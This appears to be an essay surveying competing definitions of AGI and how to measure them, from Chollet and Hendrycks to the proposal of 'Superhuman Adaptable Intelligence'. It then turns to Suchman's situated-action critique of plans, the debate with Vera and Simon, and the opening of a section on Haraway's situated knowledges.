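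Hassabis also uses a different standard for AGI. Foundation models are already general under the Turing-machine argument. But Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that a month later at Davos, Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" AGI. He defined AGI there as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of people, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists.

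Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject arguments from computability. Such arguments often rely on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, presumably including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, and that AGI is therefore mathematically impossible. Even if they are right about simulating people, a machine might match what people accomplish without reproducing how they do it, as chess programs do. Their conclusion therefore also depends on their claim that no model will ever cope with open-ended environments, and the performance of actual systems can be evidence against that claim.

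LeCun, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv answered Hassabis in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that with finite memory, time and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that we feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots. The arithmetic supports them. If a diagnosis depends on 60 yes-or-no findings, there are 2⁶⁰ possible combinations. No doctor could learn a rule that gives each combination an arbitrary verdict, because storing it would take about 10¹⁸ bits, or more than a hundred million gigabytes.

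But hardly any of these rules contain a pattern, and a doctor would have no reason to want the ones that don't. Counting them all equally makes the same assumption as the No Free Lunch theorem. The count shows that finite brains are not universal, which Hassabis accepts, but it doesn't show how many problems with a pattern people can learn to solve.

### Definitions that take people as the standard

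Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and their co-authors define AGI as performance that matches or exceeds human levels across a wide range of tasks. They divide performance into levels by the percentile of people that a system matches. A system that does as well as the median person across many tasks and one that does better than almost everybody can therefore both be general, at different levels. This definition replaces a yes-or-no question with two questions of degree, how wide the range of tasks is and how well the system performs them, although someone still has to choose the tasks and the people to compare it with.

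Hendrycks and colleagues measure AI against a well-educated adult, using abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists built this theory over about a century by looking for groups of mental tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory divides broad abilities into narrower ones, and Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the tests for machines. They leave out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, so a system could score 100% and still be unable to do a tax accountant's job. A perfect score also requires mastery of every ability tested, which is more than a degree requires.

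"A Definition of AGI" gives its ten areas equal weight but acknowledges that other weightings are possible. It also compares a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which suggests scoring a system by its weakest ability. GPT-5's total would then fall from 57% to zero, because it could not store long-term memories. The paper accepts that a system with a total of 90% and no such memory would have a kind of amnesia, and it recommends publishing the score for each area. It also warns that developers can hide a weakness by relying on a strength, for example by feeding a model its entire history again when it cannot remember it.

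OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI researcher Nils Nilsson similarly proposed in 2005 that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks people are paid to do. An economic standard measures results that matter to employers and workers, but economic value is a poor sign of breadth. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent, and mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit.

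### The argument that AGI has already arrived

On 2 February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that current language models already have general intelligence. Their argument has four main premises:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence is sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Clear cases, such as people, who have it, and pocket calculators, which do not, show roughly what is sufficient.
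3. We judge whether other people have general intelligence by what they say and do, and we should judge machines in the same way.
4. Current language models say and do enough to qualify.

The group acknowledges that some people deny that anyone has general intelligence, but sets this view aside as too disconnected from most discussion of AI. This is an odd reason, since LeCun had defended the view in a widely reported argument only two months earlier. The group's conclusion still holds in a conditional form, which Chen gives in an account by Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego: to the extent that individual people have general intelligence, current models have it too.

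The group explains what counts as sufficient breadth and depth by listing things that general intelligence does not require. A machine need not be perfect or universal, because nobody is perfect or has mastered every field. It does not need a body, because Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. It does not need goals of its own, because an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent. It also does not need to learn quickly, because a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays as well as one who took a year.

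Daniel Story, in a comment at Daily Nous, objects that the group changes its definition along the way. The group starts from the common idea of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. Later it dismisses the demand for bodily skills as a bias towards humans, although it began by comparing AGI with humans. The group could repair this by explicitly leaving out physical tasks, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. Speed of learning is harder to leave out, because a person who needed ten years for each new skill would not acquire many in a lifetime.

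The premise about judging machines by their behaviour has drawn the most criticism. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a large enough lookup table could pass any test of conversation without being intelligent. He adds that what we know about a thing's origin affects what we can infer from its appearance. A glance is enough to identify fruit in a grocery shop, but not if we know that many people have been making convincing imitations. The lookup table shows that intelligence cannot simply be defined as behaviour. It is a weaker objection to inferring intelligence from behaviour, because a large enough table would not fit in the visible universe, and any real system that copes with new conversations must use a more compact method. Maudlin replies that an unintelligent system can be much smaller, citing language models, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent.

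In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the comparison with people is unfair for a different reason. We attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of their behaviour, but we do have another explanation for language models, since engineers built them to predict text by statistical optimisation. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci adds that a system can be too complex to trace step by step without being mysterious in principle.

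No machine could meet this standard, because every machine's behaviour has a mechanical explanation, yet Vannacci allows that AGI is possible. A complete neuroscience would also explain human behaviour mechanically, but few people would conclude that humans are not intelligent. Knowing what developers trained a network to do is also different from knowing what it learned. One contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) points to research that identifies particular algorithms inside language models, which the training objective alone does not reveal.

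A more useful objection concerns how systems reach their answers. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, recall a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, including ones they had never seen. Nobody inferred that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. They also describe a study in which language models and human evaluators rated the reliability of news sources. The two often agreed, but when the evidence was mixed or thin, the people often withheld judgement while the models tended to give a confident rating. Such differences matter to both sides because they can lead to different behaviour in cases a test leaves out.

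The group describes three tiers of evidence for the claim that models already do enough. The lowest is adequate conversation. In March 2025, other researchers at San Diego found that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The next tier is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery. The group thinks current models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit ordinary people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

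Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls this circular, because engineers optimise language models to produce the same signs of thought that the tests measure. This objection is strong against a Turing test, which only measures whether a system seems human, but weaker against tasks with a result that anyone can check. Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or does not. Quattrociocchi and colleagues warn that developers train models on the tests or on very similar material. They dismissed the models' early solutions to open mathematical problems as recombinations of known techniques, sometimes applied to obscure questions.

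Part of this reply is now out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which was not obscure, and it cannot have memorised the answer because nobody had found one. But the same model scored poorly on small puzzles until OpenAI changed two settings, which supports the critics' other complaint, that success on one kind of problem does not reliably predict success on others.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse the group of weakening the original meaning of AGI, for which they cite Legg and Hutter. This accusation is less convincing because it is unclear how well people would do by Legg and Hutter's standard.

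### Chollet's measure of learning

Another contributor at Leiter Reports says the case for AGI is like firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight. Language models have far more data, memory and energy than any person, so equal results don't necessarily show equal intelligence. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* had earlier proposed a way to allow for some of these differences.

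Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. Besides skill, the calculation includes priors (the knowledge a system starts with), experience (what it has practised or seen), and generalisation difficulty (how far the tasks differ from that experience). Roughly, a system is more intelligent if it masters more unfamiliar tasks with less built-in knowledge and less experience. Chollet makes these quantities precise with algorithmic information theory, the study of description length, which Legg and Hutter also use.

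Suppose two AI hospital assistants learn to read a new kind of scan equally accurately, one from 50 labelled examples and the other from 5,000. They would score the same on a test of skill. Chollet would rate the first higher if both began with the same knowledge. But the ranking could reverse if the first assistant's developers had already trained it on a million similar scans, because it would have had far more experience in total and the new scans would differ less from what it had already seen.

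The measure explains why playing chess well is evidence of intelligence in a person but not in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have acquired the skill through an ability they could also have used for other things. A chess program's skill may come entirely from its programmers' intelligence. Chollet argues that skill at a single task was never good evidence of a machine's intelligence, unless the task was itself to acquire new skills across a broad range. This is his reply to people in AI who often complain that critics stop calling a task intelligent as soon as a machine can do it.

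Chollet accepts skill as the right measure when we want a system to do only a particular task. A hospital that needs only one kind of scan read has no reason to prefer a system that learns faster. The choice between measuring skill and measuring learning speed matters more when the work changes in ways the developers did not foresee.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues keep Chollet's emphasis on learning but drop the word "general". Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player ever. Carlsen shows how far a human can adapt to chess, yet it is not very hard to write a program that plays much better, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. Humans find walking easy and chess hard, while the reverse is true of computers, because evolution fitted us for survival in the physical world.

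The example shows that human chess ability has a low ceiling, but not that people can do only a narrow range of things. A family doctor is worse at heart surgery than a surgeon but treats a broader range of conditions. Echolocation, which they mention briefly, is a better example because many animals do it well and people do not. It would take many more such examples to show that the human range is narrow.

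They sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or anything important that people can do. OpenAI's definition, for instance, requires performance at important human work, while Chollet's requires learning. They then apply three criteria and find that each existing definition fails at least one.

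| Criterion | What it requires | Whose definitions fail |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The goal must be achievable in theory | Legg and Hutter; Morris and co-authors |
| Consistent | A definition that claims generality must be truly general | Hendrycks and colleagues; Hassabis; Chollet |
| Assessable | There must be a clear way to measure progress | OpenAI |

The criteria are reasonable, but the verdicts are less so. On feasibility, they argue that a system with finite energy would have almost none to spend on each of infinitely many tasks. This would be decisive if every task had to be learned separately, but learning one often helps with others. The verdict of inconsistency depends on reading "general" as "unlimited", which hardly anyone does in other contexts. They also list OpenAI's sentence twice, under OpenAI's name and under Morris's, and call it inconsistent in one place and impossible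 to assess in the other. They explain that a definition can fail in several ways and that they highlight only one.

Their replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks they cannot do. They measure SAI by how fast a system acquires new skills. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they reject his use of human intelligence as the benchmark because it could limit research to tasks and methods that suit people.

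However, measuring speed alone leaves out Chollet's corrections. A developer could make a system adapt quickly by training it beforehand on tasks much like those in the test. Goldfeder and colleagues might not mind, since they want useful systems and recommend learning as much general knowledge as possible in advance. But their measure would then be a weaker guide to how a system will cope with something unlike its training.

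### Which disagreements are about words

LeCun and Hassabis agree more than their exchange suggests. Both accept that finite systems specialise, and both said at Davos that current models fell short of human intelligence. Their dispute over whether to call the human range "general" is about words. The goal that LeCun and his co-authors prefer, SAI, is at least as ambitious as AGI, because a system with SAI could learn to outdo people at everything people do.

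Whether AGI has arrived also depends partly on what the term means. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. If AGI means broad performance, the conclusion can follow if the tasks are varied enough. If it means matching the adult's whole profile, as Hendrycks and colleagues require, then excelling at many tasks is not enough. The comparison with a well-educated adult comes from this stricter definition, which makes the claim sound stronger than it is. Expectations have shifted too. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, says in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* that seven years ago he would probably have called today's models AGI. He thinks they still lack the ability to learn from experience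 and produce real breakthroughs.

Other disagreements are about facts. LeCun holds that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, whereas Hassabis said at Davos that one or two more breakthroughs might be enough. Goldfeder and colleagues support LeCun's position with an argument about accumulating errors. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each word, the probability that n words are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a thousand-word answer is entirely correct 37% of the time, but a ten-thousand-word answer only about once in 22,000 attempts. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. But an agent that runs its code and tries again when it fails can correct its errors, and agents now complete long tasks, which suggests that the formula does not predict their performance well.

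Whether specialists will beat generalists is another factual question. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system that must both predict protein structures and fold laundry to do worse at proteins than a specialist. They cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and evidence that training a network on conflicting tasks can make it worse at each. They make an exception for a broad system that develops specialised parts internally. This makes the prediction hard to test, because if one model won at both tasks, they could say that it contained two specialists. Someone deciding whether to buy one system or two would still count that result as a win for the broad system.

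### Who decides what is important

Goldfeder and colleagues apply the criterion of importance inconsistently. In their abstract, SAI covers anything important that people can do, but their formal definition covers any task people can do and tests for usefulness only in tasks people cannot do. They need such a test because a system would otherwise have to adapt to endless pointless tasks. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible tests, but say the choice is largely separate from their argument and leave it to others.

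The choice affects which system scores higher. One hospital assistant might quickly learn new billing rules, while another quickly learns to recognise pain in patients who cannot speak. A test based on what employers pay for might favour the first, and one based on what patients and their families want might favour the second. Nilsson's standard of paid work would leave out the care people give relatives at home, unless somebody else is paid for similar work. Measuring the assistants' learning speeds more carefully cannot settle the choice.

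Theorists of situated knowledge ask who makes such choices and on whose behalf, and the question also applies to the older definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues decided to give ten abilities equal weight, and Chen's group decided which cases of intelligence were clear. Such choices do not make measurement impossible. Statisticians who measure inflation also choose which goods to include, and the rate can differ between a pensioner and a student. They publish the goods and their weights so that people can see whose spending the list represents and argue for changes. SAI does not yet have a published list of this kind.

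## The situated-action account: intelligence as response to circumstances

Definitions of AGI specify what a system should be able to achieve, but they don't explain how a person or a machine gets from a goal to the next action. In the early 1980s, most researchers in AI and cognitive science thought that an intelligent agent makes a plan, a series of steps that leads to its goal, and then carries it out. Lucy Suchman disputed this in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), a report for Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto that became a book in 1987.

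Suchman begins with the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin's comparison of two ways to cross the open sea. A European navigator charts a course in advance and relates every move to it, so he must change the plan before he can respond to anything unexpected. A navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, starts with a destination and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of the water on the side of the boat. He can point to the destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Cognitive scientists had taken the European as their model of purposeful action, partly because a plan is easy to turn into a program. Suchman thinks that everyone acts essentially as the Trukese navigator does, even when they have planned their actions. Her term "situated action" means that the course of an action depends in essential ways on its circumstances.

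### The photocopier and its "expert help system"

Suchman's evidence comes from watching people use a large Xerox photocopier. Users had complained that it was too complicated, which puzzled its designers. Suchman watched newcomers use it in offices for about 20 hours and was as confused as they were. She then studied a version with an "expert help system", which displayed instructions on a screen one step at a time. The designers wanted each instruction to appear when the user was ready for it, as if a colleague who knew the copier were standing by.

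The user began by answering questions on the screen about the original and the copies, such as whether the original was bound. The program entered the answers in a job specification, a form with a blank for each feature of the job. It then selected the ready-made plan for that specification, displayed the steps as instructions, and treated the plan as the user's own. The designers reasoned that the instructions described the plan, so anyone following the instructions must be following the plan.

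The program still had to determine which step of the plan the user had reached. It could detect only selections on the screen and changes in the machine, such as a cover closing or a document arriving in a tray, and it matched each of these to a place in the plan. To copy a page from a journal, for example, the user had to raise the document handler, lay the page on the glass, slide a cover over it and select Start. The program checked the steps in reverse order, starting with the last. If the copier had not printed, the program checked whether the handler was up and the cover closed, and it displayed the instruction for whatever was missing.

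This sometimes worked very well. Two users found that their page was too large for the paper and went back to request a reduction. The page was still on the glass under the closed cover, so the program skipped the instructions for placing it and displayed the Start button. The machine had no record of the users' actions and could not detect whether there was a page on the glass, although it appeared to remember what they had done. The designers had assumed that if the cover was closed, the user was ready to print.

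Later, the same pair wanted two-sided copies of a bound document, which required them to make an unbound master copy first. They made one, found that the pages of the final copies were in the wrong order, and started again. Their overall task had not changed, so they still described the document as bound, and the program's next instruction was to copy the bound pages again. They tried to get past this step by opening and closing one of the machine's parts, and eventually changed their answer to "not bound". The program had no way to represent that "bound" was correct for the whole job but not for what they were doing at that moment.

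Suchman videotaped people who were using the system for the first time. She chose tasks that had given new users trouble and otherwise left them alone. Many worked in pairs, and because people who share a task tell each other what they think is happening, they provided a running commentary without prompting. She transcribed the sessions in four columns: users' actions that the machine could not detect, users' actions that it could, what the machine did, and the designers' reasons for it. The tapes are good evidence of how a misunderstanding develops, but not of how often it happens, because Suchman picked difficult tasks and was not measuring error rates.

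### Four copies of the first page

One pair wanted four copies of a three-page unbound document. On earlier copiers, people placed pages on the glass one at a time. This copier needed all the pages together in the document handler. An instruction on the screen explained this, but there is no sign that the pair read it. Here are Suchman's four columns in condensed form.

| What the machine could not detect | What the machine detected | What the screen then showed | What the designers took this to mean |
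|---|---|---|---|
| The pair assume that pages go in one at a time | A document in the handler | An instruction to press Start | The user has loaded every page |
| They look around for a Start button and find it on the screen | A selection of Start | A notice that the copies are ready, and an instruction to remove the original | The job is complete |
| One asks whether it made four of the first page, looks at the screen and says "Okay" | An empty handler | An instruction to remove the copies | The user is clearing the trays |
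| The same user holds the second page over the handler, asks if it is time to put it in, and does so | A document in the handler | The instruction to remove the original again | The user has not yet removed the original |

The mistake happened at the first step, when the instruction was to load "all" the originals. The designers relied on each user to know how many that was. A single page satisfied the program's only test, so the next instruction appeared. By the end, the users were waiting for the machine to copy page two, and the program could not continue until they removed that page.

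The users took that instruction as confirmation because, in conversation, if a colleague watches someone do a step and then explains the next one, the first step was presumably fine. The question "So it made four of the first?" would have alerted anyone who knew the copier, but the program could not receive it. The user then looked at the screen for an answer and found a notice that the copies were ready, which was true on either understanding of the job. Suchman calls this sort of trouble a "garden path", in which nobody notices the mistake when it happens and its source is hard to find by the time something goes visibly wrong.

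People misunderstand each other just as easily, but they have better ways of finding out. Suchman cites a recording in which a doctor asks a patient about palpitations. The patient says no, his feet don't hurt, but they swell sometimes. The "no" alone would have passed as an answer, but the doctor can tell from the remark about feet that the patient does not know the word, and explains it before asking again. The copier's program received only the equivalent of the "no", so it could not detect the misunderstanding.

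Other users, instructed to close the document cover, mistakenly closed the whole assembly that contained it. This undid an earlier step, so the program returned to the instruction to open the assembly. One pair took the change of screen as approval, although one of them admitted to having "just banged it down" instead of sliding it to the left. People don't normally repeat an earlier instruction to indicate that someone has just undone a step, so the users had no reason to interpret the repetition that way. A pair who had asked for five copies thought they had failed when only one came out, although they had correctly copied the first page for the master copy. The program could not help them because it had detected no error.

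### What Suchman claims about plans

Suchman argues that plans are resources people use in deciding what to do and in explaining it afterwards. She does not deny that people plan or that planning is useful, but she writes that plans "neither determine the actual course of situated action, nor adequately reconstruct it". A plan made in advance is vague because it has to suit circumstances nobody can foresee, and an account given afterwards leaves out most of the improvising.

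A shopping list illustrates both points. A shopper can use it to decide what to look for next and when to stop, and to justify the purchases later. It does not describe how to find the beans, which aisle to visit first or how to choose between brands. A list that specified every turn through the shop would be worse, because it would fail as soon as the manager moved the bread. Suchman thinks that cognitive scientists mistook this vagueness for a defect and tried to repair it by adding detail.

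The shopper may have a more detailed plan in mind that is never written down. Suchman points out that for such a plan to be a model of the action in a strict sense, its parts would have to match the parts of the action, as the parts of a DNA model match the parts of the molecule. She thinks plans are better models of how people talk about action than of the action itself. The photocopier study gives this some support, since the instructions left users to work out what "all" or "cover" referred to. But it does not rule out unconscious plans, because a videotape cannot show what goes on in a user's brain.

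The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who was on Suchman's thesis committee, had long argued, as she does, that skilled activity is not a matter of following rules. Suchman uses his account of a blind man with a cane. When all goes well, the man is aware of the kerb rather than the cane. He examines the cane and reasons about what to do only if something goes wrong, so explicit reasoning depends on a skill that normally works without it.

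Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores applied similar ideas to computers in 1986. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, quote their example of someone who tries to send an email and gets the message "Mailbox server is reloading". The user then has to think about machinery that should have stayed out of sight. Winograd and Flores also objected to describing a manager's decision as a choice from a set of alternatives, because someone first has to pick out those alternatives from the full situation. In a computer program, the programmer has to do this before the program runs. The objection also applies to Legg and Hutter's framework, which starts from a given set of possible actions and observations.

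### Pengi and Brooks's robots

If action does not come from carrying out plans, a machine should be able to act sensibly without them. Philip Agre and David Chapman built a program that plays Pengo, a video game in which bees chase a penguin around a maze of ice blocks. The penguin can kill bees by kicking blocks at them, which also changes the maze. In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) concede that "Nobody could doubt that people often make and follow plans", but they think deciding what to do now is more basic, because the world is too complex and changes too quickly for anyone to plan everything.

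A conventional planning program would give every bee and block a name and a position, search through possible sequences of moves, and choose the best, but the bees would move while it searched. Pengi instead has rules such as "When you are being chased, run away", and it represents objects by their relation to what it is doing, as "the-block-I'm-pushing" or "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me". Agre and Chapman call these representations indexical and functional. They are indexical because, like the words "here" and "this", they refer to different things on different occasions. When the photocopier user asked whether it was time to "put it in yet", a listener had to be there to know what "it" was. The representations are functional because they pick out an object by its role in the activity.

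Suppose one bee gives up the chase and another takes over. A program that tracks bees by name has to work out which facts now apply to which bee. Pengi doesn't have to, because "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me" now refers to the new bee, and the rule about running away applies as before. But this way of referring to objects is not enough for tasks that depend on an object's identity. A nurse can take the pulse of "the patient in front of me" without knowing who it is, but a record of a penicillin allergy has to stay with a particular person from ward to ward.

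Chapman went further than Suchman, arguing in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that plans are not necessary, "or necessarily useful", in activity. He also wrote a program that stacks lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", a type of puzzle researchers had usually given to planners. It does not show that people can do without plans in longer projects, where much of what matters is out of sight. In an early paper quoted in Meaningness, Chapman and Agre proposed that abstract thought is "emergent from, or parasitic upon, concrete activity", but they had yet to find the mechanism.

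Rodney Brooks took a similar approach with mobile robots that wandered around ordinary offices. As Vera and Simon describe it, the robot's lowest layer of control used sonar every second to measure the distance to nearby objects. If something was directly ahead, this layer stopped the robot. It also treated each echo as a push away from the object and turned the robot in the direction of the combined push. A second layer made the robot wander, and a third sent it to explore distant places. The higher layers could override the lower ones, but the lowest kept avoiding obstacles while the others ran. Each layer used only the information it needed and then discarded it, so the robot had no central model of the office.

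Brooks hoped to reach the intelligence of an insect by 1990, but Vera and Simon had seen no report that he succeeded. They mention that the engineer Chuck Thorpe and his colleagues built robots much like Brooks's that worked well indoors and failed badly outdoors. Other builders agreed that a robot must respond to the world but kept using plans. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, objects only to a robot that follows a plan "blindly", without checking that its actions are having the intended effects.

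### Vera and Simon's reply

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, and Allen Newell had developed the view that intelligence consists in processing symbols. In 1993, Simon and Alonso Vera argued in the journal *Cognitive Science* that the situated approach was not an alternative to this view, because the situated systems were themselves symbolic and symbolic systems could respond to changing surroundings.

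The first part depends on what a symbol is. Vera and Simon define symbols as patterns that a system can compare with one another and that denote something, such as an object, a sensation or a movement. A symbol need not be a word, and the system need not be conscious of it. By this definition, "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me" is a symbol, even though it denotes different bees at different times. If a changing reference ruled it out, "she", "that block" and much of ordinary language would not be symbolic either. Brooks's robots also use symbols by this definition, since they convert echoes into numbers, process the numbers and issue commands to their motors.

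Vera and Simon give a similar answer to the example of the blind man's cane. An experienced driver follows a bend without thinking about the steering wheel, but the driver's brain still has to turn a complicated pattern of light into something like "the road curves to the left" and then turn that into arm movements. The process feels direct because the driver has learned to do it without attention, but the driver can use a representation without being aware of it.

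For the second part, they use the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. One symbolic program solves it from a stored list of goals without checking the pegs, so it would fail if anyone moved the disks. Another program checks the pegs before each move. It finds the largest disk that is not yet on the target peg and moves it there if it can. If another disk is in the way, it tries to move that one aside first, and so on until it finds a disk that can move. With three disks, the middle one blocks the largest and the smallest blocks the middle one, so the smallest moves first. The program then checks the pegs again and repeats the process, so if someone rearranges the disks, it continues from the new arrangement. It keeps no plan or model of the puzzle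 between moves, yet it consists entirely of symbolic rules.

Larger systems combined quick reactions with planning. Phoenix simulated fighting forest fires in Yellowstone National Park. Its bulldozers retreated by reflex from approaching flames within seconds, while a "Fireboss" planned hours ahead. Navlab, a driverless vehicle, covered half a mile of suburban road with three intersections. In one version, a neural network kept it on the road, and a separate planner with a map took over when the vehicle had to choose a turn.

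Vera and Simon's most persuasive argument is about plans. In the 1987 book, Suchman describes a canoeist who plans a route through rapids but, once in the water, will "abandon the plan and fall back on whatever skills are available". Vera and Simon reply that anyone likely to have to abandon the plan would be foolish to set out. A good plan gives a rough route and ways of getting back to it after avoiding a rock. They suggest that most plans are strategies of this kind, in which each action depends on what the person finds at the time.

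Vera and Simon acknowledge that Suchman, elsewhere on the same page, says the plan determines how the canoeist starts. They still attribute to her the view that plans have no causal effect on action, which is stronger than her thesis requires. A shopper who reads "beans" on a list walks towards the tins because of it, but the list does not determine every step. Both sides can therefore agree that the canoeist's plan matters and that it does not dictate each stroke. They disagree about the skill that takes over in the water. Vera and Simon think it consists of stored symbolic strategies, but the canoeist's behaviour does not show whether they are right.

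### The answers of Suchman, Agre and Clancey

*Cognitive Science* printed several replies in the same issue, including Suchman's *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993). Suchman (1995) later referred readers to that reply and complained that people still reduced her argument to the self-refuting claim that generalisation is impossible. She accepts that general formulations exist, are useful and have consequences on particular occasions. She asks how people produce them and make them matter in practice.

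This question also applies to Vera and Simon's example of the driver. The rule "if the road curves to the left, turn left" doesn't help at a fork where one branch curves and the other goes straight, unless something else determines which branch is "the road". Vera and Simon answer that further rules direct the driver's attention, but Suchman could ask how the driver applies those rules. Writing down a rule therefore leaves part of the skill unexplained. This does not prove that rules are insufficient, because a system can stop at rules that work well enough, and Vera and Simon admit that people sometimes make mistakes too.

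Agre's reply was *The Symbolic Worldview* (1993), a title that suggests a general outlook more than a testable hypothesis. *Lifeworld Analysis*, his later work with Ian Horswill, develops formal tools for describing how the conventions that agents maintain in their surroundings reduce the computation they need. A cook who always returns the knife to the same hook, for example, does not have to keep track of where it is. Simon had suggested in 1969 that much of the complexity of human behaviour comes from the environment, and Agre and Horswill make the environment part of what a theory of action has to describe.

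William Clancey, who had worked on expert systems, gave the most detailed answer available to the claim that everything is symbolic. In *Situated Action* (1993), he accuses Vera and Simon of a category error. A biologist can read a DNA sequence as a code, but the organism does not interpret its own DNA the way a person interprets a recipe. Vera and Simon call both the DNA and the recipe "symbolic", although only an outside observer treats the DNA as a symbol. Similarly, a set of rules may describe a driver's behaviour accurately without being stored in the driver's brain.

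Clancey also objects that such a broad definition explains little. If Brooks's robots are symbol systems, he argues, then so are vending machines, cats and people, and the term no longer helps anyone design a better robot. The objection is a good one, because Vera and Simon make their theory hard to refute by counting nearly every working system as an example of it. They say in a footnote that they believe Navlab's neural network is symbolic, but they give no argument for this.

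Clancey's own theory is less secure. He thinks the brain forms new patterns of activity, in which perception and movement shape each other, rather than storing and retrieving descriptions. He calls this a highly simplified set of hypotheses. To show that symbolic models leave something out, he asks what people can do that computer programs cannot. The list of such abilities was long in 1993 but has since become much shorter. But this progress does not vindicate Vera and Simon's theory of the mind, because it comes largely from neural networks that learn their skills from examples rather than from rules written by researchers.

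*Situated cognition*, a later paper on the exchange, concludes that Vera and Simon rebutted many of the situated claims but overlooked a reading that might contain a revolutionary insight. The way rival camps argue was part of the problem. The psychologist Donald Norman, quoted in LibreTexts' *Symbols and Situations*, wrote in 1993 that supporters of a new approach emphasise the flaws of the old one, while defenders of the old one play down those flaws and deny that the new approach is new.

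### One photocopier, or machines in general

*On rereading* (Duguid, 2013) presents two possible diagnoses when a machine fails to communicate intelligently, a lack of computing power or a mistaken idea of what communication is. More power alone would not have helped the photocopier, since a faster processor would only have displayed the wrong instruction sooner. But engineers can also use more power to run a different design, so later machines need not be built on the same mistaken idea.

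Some of the copier's faults were easy to fix. Suchman points out that the designers could have added a test for a document of more than one page. But she adds that an observer learns what the users want from their talk, and that a test is a substitute for hearing it. Each new test would prevent one misunderstanding the designers had thought of. This limitation affects any machine that detects a fixed set of actions and gives each a fixed meaning, as many online forms still do.

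A machine that can take part in conversation has more information about its user's situation. A language model with a microphone could receive the question "So it made four of the first?" and explain that all the pages go in together. Suchman's study doesn't show that such a machine is impossible, and she hopes in her conclusion that a better theory of action will help people design new technology. But the same kind of trouble can recur whenever the machine lacks access to a relevant circumstance. Suppose an AI assistant in a hospital asks a nurse to confirm that all the patient's medicines have been checked. The nurse checks everything on the screen and says yes, but the patient has other tablets at home. The assistant moves on to the next question, and the nurse takes this as a sign that the list was complete.

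The objection about plans does not apply to the universal account, because AIXI recalculates after every observation. In this respect it is more like the Trukese navigator than the European one. In the copier's place, it would allow for both a one-page document and the first page of a longer one.

The disagreement begins with the choice of what the agent can observe and do. The copier's designers gave it no access to what users said, and no calculation on the signals it did receive could have recovered this. Suchman thinks no list of relevant circumstances could be complete, because every remark has an indefinite range of features that might turn out to matter. Vera and Simon reply that no organism deals with its situation in full, so a machine does not have to either. They are right that a machine can act well without a complete description, but it still needs enough information about the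 situation for its task, and how much it needs differs between copying a document and treating a patient.

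## The situated-knowledge account: whose knowledge an AI system carries

Suchman's photocopier misled its users partly because it could not detect what they were saying. Better sensors might have helped, but someone would still have had to decide what the signals meant, just as the designers had decided that a closed cover meant the user was ready to print. Theorists of situated knowledge examine such decisions to study what we have called partial viewpoint. They ask who decided what a system treats as a fact, a normal case or a good answer, and whether the people affected can dispute it.

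### Haraway's argument about objectivity

*Situated Knowledges* (Haraway, 1988) addresses a disagreement among feminists about science. Some held that every scientific claim is a move in a struggle for power. Haraway had found this view attractive because it showed that any claim has a history and can be contested. But it also left feminists with no way to say that their own account was more accurate than anyone else's. She wanted to recognize that claims have histories and still have faithful accounts of a real world.

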